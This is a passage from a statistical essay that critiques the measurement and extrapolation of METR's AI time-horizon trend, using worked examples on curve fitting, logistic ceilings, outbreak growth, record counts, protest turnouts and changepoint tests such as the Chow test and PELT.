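Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They re-analysed results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, replacing the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of length with a flexible curve that could bend but never fall. One version also estimated a separate difficulty for each task from which models had solved it. To check the fits, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both versions predicted better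 than the straight-line method on all 12 of their measures, though for most individual models the improvement was too small to be sure of.

Difficulty barely changed with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in close to a straight line elsewhere. A slight improvement can therefore move a model's horizon from the bottom of that range to the top. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

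This matters little for the long-run trend. The estimates that changed most were for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The six models are near the middle of the series, where points have little effect on the slope. They would matter much more in a trend that started with them. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that the logarithms of METR's horizons follow their own estimates of each model's overall ability almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's numbers may therefore describe general performance on the suite better than the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

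The relationship may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again, so that horizons grow quickly while ability improves slowly, or it could steepen. Cotra suggests that it could flatten because people can divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces far more easily than a one-hour debugging task. If AI agents can reliably complete 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, their horizons on longer projects might rise sharply without much further improvement in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a large project cleanly can itself be a long task.

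Lewis raises a problem at the other end of the scale, where METR's tasks change from very short ones to longer ones with many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 98 to 99 per cent, its chance of completing 50 steps in a row rises from 36 to 61 per cent. The longer tasks may therefore separate models more sharply, and some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from models moving from the short tasks to the longer ones.

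The growth rate also depends on how success is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. People also fail more often on long tasks, so the standard drops as tasks get longer. With this definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 per cent horizon over the same period. A doubling time is therefore ambiguous unless the definition of the horizon is given with it.

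Changing the required success rate can shift the level of the time horizons without changing their growth rate. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80 per cent horizons are wrong by a factor of ten. If that error is constant, it equals 3.3 doublings, or just over a year of growth at one doubling every four months.

### Do the tasks stand in for real work?

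Nathan Witkin makes the most sweeping criticism in *Against the METR graph*. He thinks the human times are such poor data that neither the horizons nor their growth mean much. Most of the engineers METR timed came from its staff's professional networks. There were only about three successful attempts per task, and METR paid by the hour, which rewarded slow work. On problems from METR's own software, the people who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired engineers.

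The objection about pay is weaker than it looks, because METR also paid bonuses. For example, an engineer on 80 dollars an hour who succeeded at a task that takes four hours on average earned a bonus of 160 dollars, which is half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time. With that bonus, someone who took eight hours earned 800 dollars, or 100 an hour, while someone who took two hours earned 320 dollars, or 160 an hour. The fastest person received another 320 dollars. Working slowly paid more per task but less per hour, so the incentive depended on whether the engineer had other paid work to do.

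The gap between maintainers and hired engineers is strong evidence that the recorded times are too long for people who know the code. If they are too long by the same factor on every task, the slope doesn't change. Witkin replies that experts would save the most time on long tasks, which would stretch METR's scale. But if the error rose from zero on one-second tasks to a factor of 18 on 30-hour tasks, k would be 1.33, and growth would still be fast, with a doubling time of 9.3 months instead of 7.

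Some of Witkin's other evidence points the opposite way. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR found that people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Subtracting five minutes of this overhead halves a 10-minute task but barely changes a five-hour one. The ratio of their lengths almost doubles, so correcting for the overhead would make the trend steeper.

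Witkin also objects that METR's intervals ignore the uncertainty in the human times, and expects that including it would make them enormous. When ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals for the horizons widened by 14 per cent. That calculation can't correct for an unrepresentative group of engineers, but it suggests that having few attempts per task is a smaller problem than having few tasks.

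Training data could distort the slope more, because if newer models have seen more of the answers, their horizons rise faster than their ability. Witkin estimated that about a third of the tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours in the original suite had public solutions, and that almost two-thirds carried some risk of this. By METR's count, about 15 per cent of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public. Barry found that leaving them out changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10 per cent, sometimes upwards; Opus 4.6 was the exception. Leaked answers therefore seem unlikely to explain the long-run trend. Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the suite had a large share of cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which AI companies were already training their models to solve.

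Even if the times were accurate, the tasks might not resemble ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, a program can mark them, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. METR scored its tasks for 16 features that make real work messier, and none of the models in its original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Kwa accepts that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for METR's tasks, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

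METR has defended the trend by showing that horizons also grow on other benchmarks. Witkin replied in a comment on the news site Transformer that those benchmarks have the same faults, including guessed task lengths and heavy training by the AI companies, so their agreement proves little. This seems right as far as it goes, since agreement between measures cannot rule out errors they share. METR's November update moved further from tasks that a program can score. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

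*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, METR's scale implies horizons for the companies' models that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they are subject to the index's uncertainties too. The article also gives a ratio of 133, which compares OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September. The ratio of 33 is fairer because it compares like with like.

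Some of the gap could come from tasks that nobody could have completed, as Naam also discusses. Suppose 15 per cent of the requests at a company are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80 per cent of all requests, a model must then succeed on 94 per cent of the possible ones. With the curve for Opus 4.6, this alone makes the measured horizon ten times shorter. At high success rates, a horizon depends heavily on how many tasks are broken or impossible. Kwa similarly points out that if 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty, the 99 per cent horizon would be zero for every model.

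The comparison is still strong evidence against reading horizons as the length of work a company can hand over. Kwa had warned against that reading in January, partly because some work needs a success rate of 98 per cent or more before it is worth automating. The comparison is weaker evidence against the growth rate, because the ratio of 33 could be constant. Horizons for real work would then be growing just as fast as METR's, but five doublings behind, which is about three years at the long-run pace.

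Naam argues that the ratio is not constant, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continued, the benchmark would be overstating the growth rate as well as the level. But in four months the horizon would grow by only a little more than half a doubling at the long-run pace, or by one doubling if it doubled every four months. A change that small is hard to measure unless the internal horizons are far more precise than METR's. The work may also have changed, because employees who see a model improve are likely to give it harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down its success rate at any given length. To separate this effect from slow progress, OpenAI would have to run its June and October models on the same internal tasks.

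## Could another curve, or no growth at all, produce the same points?

All the doubling times so far are based on the assumption that the points come from an exponential curve. But a log-linear fit returns a growth rate for any set of positive numbers, including numbers that grew in some other way or did not grow at all. These are the usual alternatives to exponential growth, with t as the time since the start.

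| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | b/y | Lengthens |
| Power law | y = a·t^m | m/t | Lengthens |
| Exponential | y = y₀·e^(rt) | r | Constant |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | k(1 − y/L) | Almost constant at first, then lengthens |
| Hyperbolic | y = a / (T − t) | y/a | Shortens |

A logistic curve starts out almost exponential, reaches half its ceiling L at its midpoint t₀, and then levels off. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and y becomes infinite at time T. No real quantity can do that, so a hyperbolic curve can describe only a limited stretch of accelerating growth.

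Suppose a conference draws 100, 160, 220, 340 and 450 people in five successive years. The table shows four curves fitted to the logarithms of these counts by least squares. Each curve has two adjustable parameters. For the power law, m is fixed at 2 and the start date can vary.

| Year | Attendance | Linear | Square of time | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 98 | 105 | 125 |
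| 2 | 160 | 172 | 160 | 152 | 154 |
| 3 | 220 | 250 | 238 | 222 | 199 |
| 4 | 340 | 327 | 330 | 323 | 284 |
| 5 | 450 | 404 | 437 | 471 | 495 |
| 9 | – | 713 | 1,020 | 2,120 | Infinite since year 6.4 |

The exponential curve comes within 5 per cent of every count, the square of time within 8 per cent, and even the straight line within 14 per cent. The exponential doubles every 1.8 years, so year 9 is a little over two doublings after the last count. By then it predicts twice as many people as the square of time and three times as many as the straight line.

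### A ceiling that nobody can see yet

A logistic curve has a third adjustable number, its ceiling, which the five counts barely constrain. A curve with a ceiling of 700 fits the counts to within about 9 per cent and forecasts 660 people in year 9. With a ceiling of 1,000, the fit is within about 5 per cent and the forecast is 860. With a ceiling of 2,000, the fit is within about 4 per cent and the forecast is 1,250. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the ceiling runs from a little over 500 to infinity, where the curve becomes exponential.

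The ceiling is hard to detect early because the growth rate, k(1 − y/L), is still 90 per cent of its initial value when y is a tenth of the ceiling, L. An analyst would have to detect that 10 per cent drop, but even these unusually tidy counts determine the average growth rate only to within about 15 per cent. A curve with a lower ceiling and faster initial growth also passes through almost the same points.

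In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) tested how well a Bayesian method could recover a curve's ceiling from five points. The true ceiling was 1, and the last point was at 0.27. They ran the test 500 times, adding random errors of 0.05 to each point. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they gave the method the true growth rate. These averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because it began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The average of that range is already 1, so data with no information would also have given the right answer on average.

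Sandberg and colleagues describe curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling and then begin to slow. Early data from such a curve, however plentiful or accurate, cannot distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Something similar can happen when a product spreads first among enthusiasts, because their behaviour may be no guide to how everybody else will behave.

Sandberg and colleagues found that early logistic fits tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. One logistic forecast of COVID-19 from July 2020 put the worldwide total at 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times that. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply from the beginning.

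More data help a great deal once they include the slowdown, but not always before then. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) simulated outbreaks with a known final size and fitted the model to longer and longer stretches of each one. The final size was the hardest number to estimate. With noisy counts, its uncertainty could even increase as growth began to slow, and fell sharply only when the data extended past the peak. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) also concluded that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives.

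The same dispute has arisen over AI time horizons. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), fitted an exponential to 12 leading models and found that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. It did not estimate a ceiling, because the start of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential and 12 points were too few for curves with more parameters. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 models released up to November 2025. Its midpoint was 6 June 2025, close to the end of the data, as Sandberg and colleagues would have predicted.

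This logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the logistic curve was fitted to minimise this error, which is measured in ordinary units, while METR minimised errors in the logarithms of the horizons. The few longest horizons dominate the total error in ordinary units. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present their curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

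Their logistic curve also fits later measurements badly. Its midpoint is in June 2025 and its ceiling is twice its height there, so no model should ever exceed twice the June 2025 horizon. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. For that to fit under the ceiling, the horizon in June 2025 would have had to be at least about 6 hours, but even Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of less than 5.

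### Choosing between curves with few points

A curve with more adjustable numbers can always get at least as close to the data as a simpler version of itself, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for complexity. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is the most common one. For a least-squares fit it is

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2k

where n is the number of points, S is the sum of the squared misses and k is the number of estimated parameters. The curve with the lowest AIC wins. The scatter around the curve counts as a parameter, so a log-linear fit has k = 3 and a logistic curve with an unknown ceiling has k = 4.

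In small samples AIC is too lenient towards complicated curves. A corrected version, AICc, adds

2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

With four points and three parameters, the denominator of this fraction is zero and AICc is undefined, so it cannot be used even for a log-linear fit to the first four London protests.

| Points | Correction for k = 3 | Correction for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Undefined | Undefined |
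| 5 | 24 | Undefined |
| 6 | 12 | 40 |
| 8 | 6 | 13.3 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 4 |

These numbers are large, because a difference of 6 means one curve has about 20 times as much support as the other. For the five conference counts, the logistic curve scores nearly 2 points better than the exponential on plain AIC, so an analyst relying on AIC would report a ceiling of roughly 1,150 people. AICc cannot be used to compare the two curves on these counts.

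In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used plain AIC to choose between a straight line and two S-shaped curves for the best AI scores on five benchmarks, with 7 to 10 points for each. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 94 per cent scored 25.9 and the straight line 27.0, where lower is better. But the logistic curve had four parameters plus the scatter, fitted to only seven points. The small-sample correction adds 60 to its score and 8 to the line's, which makes the line the better choice. The correction also reverses the other two cases in which Krakauer chose an S-shaped curve, one of which had an impossible ceiling of 104 per cent. Scores may still have a ceiling, but there are too few points to locate it.

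Curves with the same number of parameters are easier to compare, because the corrections cancel. For the conference, the square of time has 1.4 times as much support as the exponential, so the two are practically tied. The exponential has more than 400 times as much support as the hyperbolic curve, but this ratio depends on the counts' own scatter, which is only about 5 per cent and may be small by chance. If other conferences showed that attendance normally strays from its trend by a factor of 1.5, as it did at the London protests, the exponential would have only 1.3 times as much support as the hyperbolic curve.

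People more often defend a trend by quoting R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. On a logarithmic scale it is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

The second sum grows with the total rise in the series, so almost any rising curve will have a high R² when fitted to a series that has grown fourfold. For the conference, R² is 0.994 for both the exponential and the square of time, 0.97 for the straight line and 0.93 for the hyperbolic curve. An analyst who tried only the straight line would probably have judged it a good fit.

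Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, simulated data from known curves and fitted several candidate curves to them. Even when the true curve had up to 500 times as much support as a rival, the R² values of the two differed only in the third to fifth decimal place. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns against using a high R² to justify a law, and reports R² above 0.99 for all its straight-line fits to the logarithms of city sizes.

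METR's R² of at least 0.96 is therefore weak evidence by itself. The other curves' failure to fit the data is better evidence, but it was detectable only because horizons had doubled about ten times over the period. The conference's attendance doubled only about twice, which makes the curves much harder to tell apart.

### Outbreaks that grew more slowly than exponentially

Epidemiologists have studied this problem more than anyone, because a new disease gives them a few weeks of counts and an urgent need for a forecast. Textbook models assume that people mix at random, which makes early growth exponential. Gerardo Chowell, an epidemiologist at Georgia State University, and several colleagues replaced that assumption with a more flexible one, the generalised-growth model:

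C′(t) = r·C(t)^p

Here C is the total number of cases so far, C′ is the rate of new cases, and p sets how strongly that rate depends on C. Growth is exponential if p = 1, and the rate of new cases is constant if p = 0. For p between 0 and 1, C eventually grows as time to the power 1/(1 − p), so p = 0.5 gives growth as the square of time.

A value of p only slightly below 1 makes a large difference. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, simulated 500 outbreaks with p = 0.96 and r = 0.4 a day, starting from one case. They fitted an exponential to the first 15 days and extrapolated it for another 15, and the forecasts soon ran far above the simulated outbreaks. Without random noise, the formula gives 217 cases on day 15 and about 18,000 on day 30. An exponential curve through the first case and the day-15 count gives 47,000 on day 30.

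According to Chowell and Viboud, p varied widely among real outbreaks. It was above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco and a plague epidemic in Bombay in 1905, about 0.5 for HIV/AIDS in Japan, and about 0.4 for foot-and-mouth disease on farms in Uruguay. In the United States, total AIDS cases grew as the cube of time in the 1980s, although most modellers had expected exponential growth.

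In the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic, Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2015, *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*) found periods of roughly exponential growth in the running national totals of Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia, but the totals in individual districts grew roughly linearly or as the square of time. The national totals rose faster partly because the virus kept reaching new districts, one every 10 to 13 days on average in each country. Running totals look smoother than they should, as King and colleagues showed, and Chowell's group could not correct for late reports. But they saw the same slower-than-exponential growth in 22 areas, including the district where the epidemic began, before anyone had tried to control it there.

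Chowell and colleagues suggest that Ebola spread mainly to relatives and carers, and that many of these people's contacts were already infected. If each case can infect only its nearest neighbours on a grid, the outbreak's area grows as the square of time. Changes in people's behaviour could also have slowed Ebola's spread.

On such a curve the doubling time keeps lengthening. If counts grow as the square of time, the doubling time at time t is t × (ln 2)/2, which is 15 days after six weeks and 29 days after twelve. Someone who measured 15 days at week six and assumed it would stay constant would expect a 55-fold increase by week 18, but the actual increase would be ninefold. Exponential forecasts greatly overestimated the final size of the Ebola epidemic, and Chowell and colleagues recommend using them for no more than one or two months ahead. Forecasters might have seen the problem in district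 figures, but these became public only in November 2014, after the main surge, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*.

### Rising lines from flat data

A series can also appear to grow when nothing is changing. Suppose a group holds ten protests and the turnouts are independent draws from the same distribution. The latest of n turnouts is equally likely to hold any rank, so it is the largest yet with probability 1/n. As *Extremes and Records* (2019) shows, the average number of records is then

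1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10 = 2.9

The first protest is always a record, so even without growing, the group can expect to announce its "largest protest ever" about twice more. The chance of four or more records is 29 per cent. Records become rarer as a flat series continues, and a hundred protests would produce only 5.2 on average. A group that still breaks its record at every second or third event after dozens of events is probably growing.

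A frontier plot shows the best result so far at each date, so it can never fall. If turnout varies around a constant level by a factor of about 1.5, as at the London protests, the highest turnout after ten events is typically almost double the first. An analyst who fits a line to the running record will therefore report a doubling time even though the underlying level is constant.

Testing more candidates raises the frontier too. If K independent scores have random errors of typical size τ, the highest exceeds the average by about τ√(2 ln K), according to *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of picking the best of many test results in machine learning. Going from 20 candidates to 60 raises the multiplier of τ only from 2.45 to 2.86. Errors that all candidates share, such as those from an unusually easy set of questions, raise every score equally and so don't widen this gap. A growing number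 of AI models can therefore make a frontier rise slightly, but neither effect comes close to explaining ten doublings of METR's horizons.

The choice of start date can be more misleading in a short series. Four turnouts drawn from an unchanging distribution have a 1 in 24 chance of arriving in rising order. But if someone searches ten such turnouts for any four in a row that rise, the chance of finding them is 23 per cent. For three in a row, it is 77 per cent. A campaign may do this without any dishonesty, by starting its chart at the point when everybody remembers turnout beginning to rise.

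Most groups also have several series to choose from. A campaign could count marchers, sign-ups, donors, members or followers, and will naturally publish the chart that looks most impressive. With five independent flat series of ten counts each, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one contains four rising counts in a row. Real series from one organisation tend to move together, which lowers this figure. Readers can't correct for the selection unless they know which other charts the group looked at. An analyst can avoid this problem by naming the series and the start date before seeing the counts.

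### What does a mechanism add?

When several curves fit the points about equally well, knowing what produces the growth sometimes helps us choose between them. An infected person infects others, so new cases should be roughly proportional to existing ones at first. That is a reason to expect exponential growth, and Chowell's work on Ebola also shows what would stop the growth from being exponential. METR's trend has less theoretical support. Nguyen and Fithian call the rise in horizons "entirely empirical".

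Ge and colleagues explain the horizons by treating a model's ability as the product of several technologies, such as the basic language model and training it to reason step by step. Each technology follows its own logistic curve. In the simplified version that they analyse mathematically, every technology contributes the same growth rate until its midpoint and almost none afterwards. The total growth rate is therefore proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet reached their midpoints, and it falls in steps unless new ones keep arriving. Similarly, new districts kept the national totals growing in the Ebola epidemic. On this account, a long exponential trend partly reflects how regularly breakthroughs have come. But their version with two technologies and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so it would have been hard to distinguish them using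 earlier data.

PauseAI UK also proposes a mechanism for the growth of its protests. People differ in how much evidence they need before they worry about superhuman AI, and the group models these thresholds as a bell curve. As AI improves, the evidence passes more people's thresholds. The group argues that if capabilities keep progressing exponentially, the number of worried people will grow "commensurately".

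This can be checked with a normal distribution, the standard bell curve. Let z be the position of the evidence, in standard deviations from the average threshold, and let it move at a constant speed v. The share of people whose thresholds it has passed is Φ(z), the area under the curve to the left of z. The growth rate of that share is

v × φ(z) / Φ(z)

where φ(z) is the height of the curve. The ratio φ/Φ is 4.2 at z = −4, 2.4 at z = −2 and 0.8 at the centre. It falls all the way, so a threshold moving at constant speed produces a falling growth rate from the very beginning, well before most people are worried.

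Suppose that each of the United Kingdom's roughly 69 million people would join a march once the evidence passed their personal threshold. The 300 people who marched in February 2026 are those whose thresholds had been passed, and turnout was doubling every 7 months at that time.

| Marchers | Doubling time at that point | Date reached | Date reached with a constant 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 months | February 2026 | February 2026 |
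| 10,000 | 8 months | Spring 2029 | Early 2029 |
| 100,000 | 10 months | Late 2031 | Early 2031 |
| 1 million | 13 months | Early 2035 | Late 2032 |

If only a fixed share of worried people march, growth slows sooner, because the worried group is larger and already nearer the centre of the curve. If that share were 1 in 1,000, the number of marchers could not exceed 69,000.

So the bell curve does not imply steady doubling, although for the first three years it would be almost impossible to tell the two apart from turnouts. The slowdown also depends on the assumption that each doubling of AI capability moves the evidence by the same distance. If people respond to capability in a way that makes each doubling move the evidence further than the last, the growth rate could hold steady or rise. AI capability has no natural scale, so the mechanism is compatible with either outcome. Some distributions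 also look much like a normal curve in the middle but have thicker tails, and these would produce nearly exponential early growth even if the evidence moved at a constant speed. Nobody has measured the tail of public concern from which the first few hundred marchers come.

The mechanism is still useful if it leads to predictions about something other than turnout. Repeated surveys could show whether worry in the general population rises as AI improves. Miller also said that he would rather measure the group's prospects in AI progress than in years, because its growth probably depends on what AI can do. If so, turnout should track AI capability more closely than time, and protests should stop growing if AI stops improving. His other explanation, that attendance depends on organising effort, predicts that a well-organised protest would draw a crowd even during a lull in AI progress. The turnouts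 so far cannot show which explanation is right, because the group gained staff and volunteers while AI improved.

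## When does a bend in a trend show a real change of pace?

Each of the curves compared so far follows one formula throughout. A growth rate can also change on a particular date, perhaps because of a new technology, law or way of counting. Statisticians call such a date a changepoint, and they find one by comparing the fit of a single line with that of a line that bends or jumps. They then need to know how much better the second line would fit by chance alone.

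### Dates chosen in advance and dates found by searching

The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, is for a date that the analyst picked without looking at the data. Fit one line to the whole series and add up its squared misses to get S₁. Then fit one line to the points before the date and another to the points after it, and add up their squared misses to get S₂. The test statistic is

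F = [(S₁ − S₂) / q] / [S₂ / (n − p)]

where n is the number of points, p is the number of parameters in the model with the change, and q is how many of those the single line lacks. Two separate lines have two heights and two slopes, so p = 4 and q = 2. If nothing changed, F exceeds the following thresholds only 5 per cent of the time.

| Number of points | F needed for two separate lines |
|---|---|
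| 5 | 199.5 |
| 6 | 19.0 |
| 8 | 6.9 |
| 12 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 3.6 |
| Very many | 3.0 |

The four London protests are too few for this test. With only two points per line, both lines fit perfectly whatever the turnouts were, so S₂ is zero.

Usually nobody knows the date of a possible break beforehand. The sup-F test calculates F at every date except those near the ends of the series and keeps the largest value. Testing many dates makes a large F more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold must be higher. In a long series where only one parameter can change, such as the average level, the threshold for a date fixed in advance is 3.84. If the search covers the middle 70 per cent of the series, the threshold is about 8.7, according to tables by the econometrician Donald Andrews. An analyst who searches but still uses 3.84 will find a break in about 40 per cent of long series in which nothing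 changed. Choosing a date because the chart bends there is also a search, so 3.84 is too low in that case too.

Segmented regression joins the two lines at the changepoint τ:

y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ)

If y is a logarithm, the growth rate is b before τ and b + d afterwards. A computer tries many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Analysts often compare the bent line with a straight one using AIC or BIC. BIC adds a penalty of ln n for each parameter, where AIC adds 2. The date τ counts as a parameter too.

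A long series may contain several changes. PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", gives every segment a cost that measures how badly the model fits it, adds a fixed penalty for each break, and finds the set of breaks with the lowest total. It works from left to right. The best total up to year t is the lowest value, over every possible last break s, of

best total up to s + cost of the segment from s to t + penalty

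PELT is fast because it stops considering any year that can no longer be the last break. The analyst has to choose the penalty, which takes the place of a threshold.

Bayesian changepoint models estimate the probability that a change happened on each date. The analyst starts with a probability for every date, often the same for all, multiplies it by how probable the data would be if the change had happened then, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. This is a good way to show uncertainty about when a change happened. But a model that assumes exactly one change will divide the full 100 per cent among the dates even if nothing changed, so "no change" needs a probability too.

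### Explosions in British coal mines

Statisticians often demonstrate these methods on a list of the 191 explosions that killed at least ten men in British coal mines between March 1851 and March 1962.

| Years | Explosions |
|---|---|
| 1851–1860 | 31 |
| 1861–1870 | 33 |
| 1871–1880 | 35 |
| 1881–1890 | 26 |
| 1891–1900 | 10 |
| 1901–1910 | 13 |
| 1911–1920 | 5 |
| 1921–1930 | 7 |
| 1931–1940 | 16 |
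| 1941–1950 | 11 |
| 1951–1962 | 4 |

For Poisson counts, the likelihood ratio statistic does the job of F. With A explosions in the first a years and B in the remaining b years, it is

2 × [A ln(A/a) + B ln(B/b) − (A + B) ln((A + B)/(a + b))]

The test statistic is largest, at 70, when the break is placed at the end of 1891. This is far above the threshold of about 8.7 for a break date found by searching. There were 127 explosions in the 41 years up to the break, or 3.1 a year, and 64 in the next 71 years, or 0.9 a year.

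The date of the change is less certain. With equal starting probabilities for every year and broad assumptions about the two rates, a Bayesian model gives these probabilities for the last year of the old rate.

| 1886 | 1887 | 1888 | 1889 | 1890 | 1891 | 1892 | 1893 | Any other year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11% | 4% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 9% | 4% | 7% |

A statistic of 70 rules out a constant rate, but it doesn't show that the change was sudden. A smooth exponential decline over the whole period scores about 61. The model with a break still has an AIC about 7 points lower, even with the penalty for its extra parameter. That is good evidence for a break, but much weaker than the comparison with a constant rate suggests.

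The number of breaks PELT reports depends on the penalty. Each additional break adds two parameters, a date and a rate, so a BIC-style penalty is 2 ln 112, or 9.4. A second break at the end of 1947 improves the fit by 11.0, so PELT would include it. With a penalty of 3 ln 112, or 14.2, PELT would report only the break around 1891.

The change is clear largely because the series is long. The six years from 1889 to 1894 had 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 explosions. Testing these counts alone for a change after 1891 gives a statistic of 1.6, which is below even the threshold for a date fixed in advance. The twenty years from 1882 to 1901 give 9.2, barely above the threshold for a date found by searching the data, and they put the change in 1896. The rate fell threefold, and the yearly counts had little extra scatter, with a variance within the two periods only about 1.05 times what the Poisson model predicts.

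### Six points and false breaks

Suppose a series has six evenly spaced points and any bend is known beforehand to come in the middle. In a segmented regression, the standard error of the change in growth rate equals σ, the typical scatter of the logarithms around the trend. With three degrees of freedom left, the change must exceed 3.18 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If points typically miss the trend by a factor of 1.5, as at the London protests, growth of 1.5-fold per step would have to rise to an estimated 5.4-fold per step to be significant. With twenty points at the same spacing, a rise to 1.7-fold would be enough.

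Overdispersion produces false breaks when an analyst uses a Poisson model. If the true variance is ten times the mean and the growth rate has not changed, the likelihood ratio statistic for a break at a date fixed in advance averages about 10 instead of 1, and it exceeds 3.84 more than half the time. Dividing the statistic by the dispersion factor corrects this if the factor is known.

Errors that persist from one point to the next can also be mistaken for a real change, because a run of high values looks like a new level. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, a long and otherwise steady series will show a "significant" change at a fixed date about a quarter of the time.

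A changed definition is harder to deal with, because the break in the published count is real. A series counting AI safety staff that switched from McAleese's old method to the new one in 2022 would jump by 70 per cent, and more data on either side would only strengthen the evidence for a break. The remedy is to list the dates of known changes in method first, allow for a step at each one, and then test whether any other break remains.

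### Did METR's trend speed up in 2024?

METR's original study of time horizons, in March 2025, found a doubling time of about 7 months. It also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every 3 to 5 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, points out that this suspicion was based on only six models.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the horizons that METR measured on its original tasks, so readers can test the evidence. Five models set new records between June 2024 and February 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 19 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes. A log-linear fit to these five gives a doubling time of 5.0 months, and the 95 per cent interval of 3.7 to 7.5 months includes the old pace. Adding OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a horizon of 9 minutes, at its original release date of May 2024 shortens the estimate to 4.0 months, with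 an interval of 2.9 to 6.4 months.

So whether the interval includes 7 months depends on one extra model at the start. The calculation also treats the 2024 start date as if it had been chosen in advance. For the nine record-setting models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a segmented regression with a bend at the start of 2024 fits hardly better than a straight line. The speed-up was therefore little more than a reasonable guess in March 2025.

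The best way to check the guess was to test later models on the same tasks. Six more models set records between April and November 2025, ending with Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. The eleven records since June 2024 give a doubling time of 4.6 months, with an interval from 4.1 to 5.3. For all fifteen records since 2019, a bend fixed at the start of 2024 has an F of 4.6, just short of the 4.75 needed for significance. A search for the best-fitting date gives October 2024, with an F of about 10. The doubling time is 6.6 months before then and 4.6 months after. Epoch AI's own search found the same month and an increase in pace of about 40 per cent.

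An F of 10 passes the threshold of 8.7, but that threshold applies to long series with independent errors. Successive AI models share training methods and often come from the same few companies, so their errors are not independent. The estimated doubling time also depends heavily on where the series ends. Horizons doubled every 3.8 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, but the estimate is 5.8 months if the series stops five days earlier, at OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

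### New models or new tasks?

In January 2026, METR's Time Horizon 1.1 kept the method of calculation but added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. Here are its doubling times beside those for the records on the original tasks.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019–2025 | 187 days | 176–200 days |
| Original | 2023–2025 | 172 days | 152–200 days |
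| Original | June 2024–2025 | 140 days | 123–162 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023–2025 | 131 days | 107–161 days |

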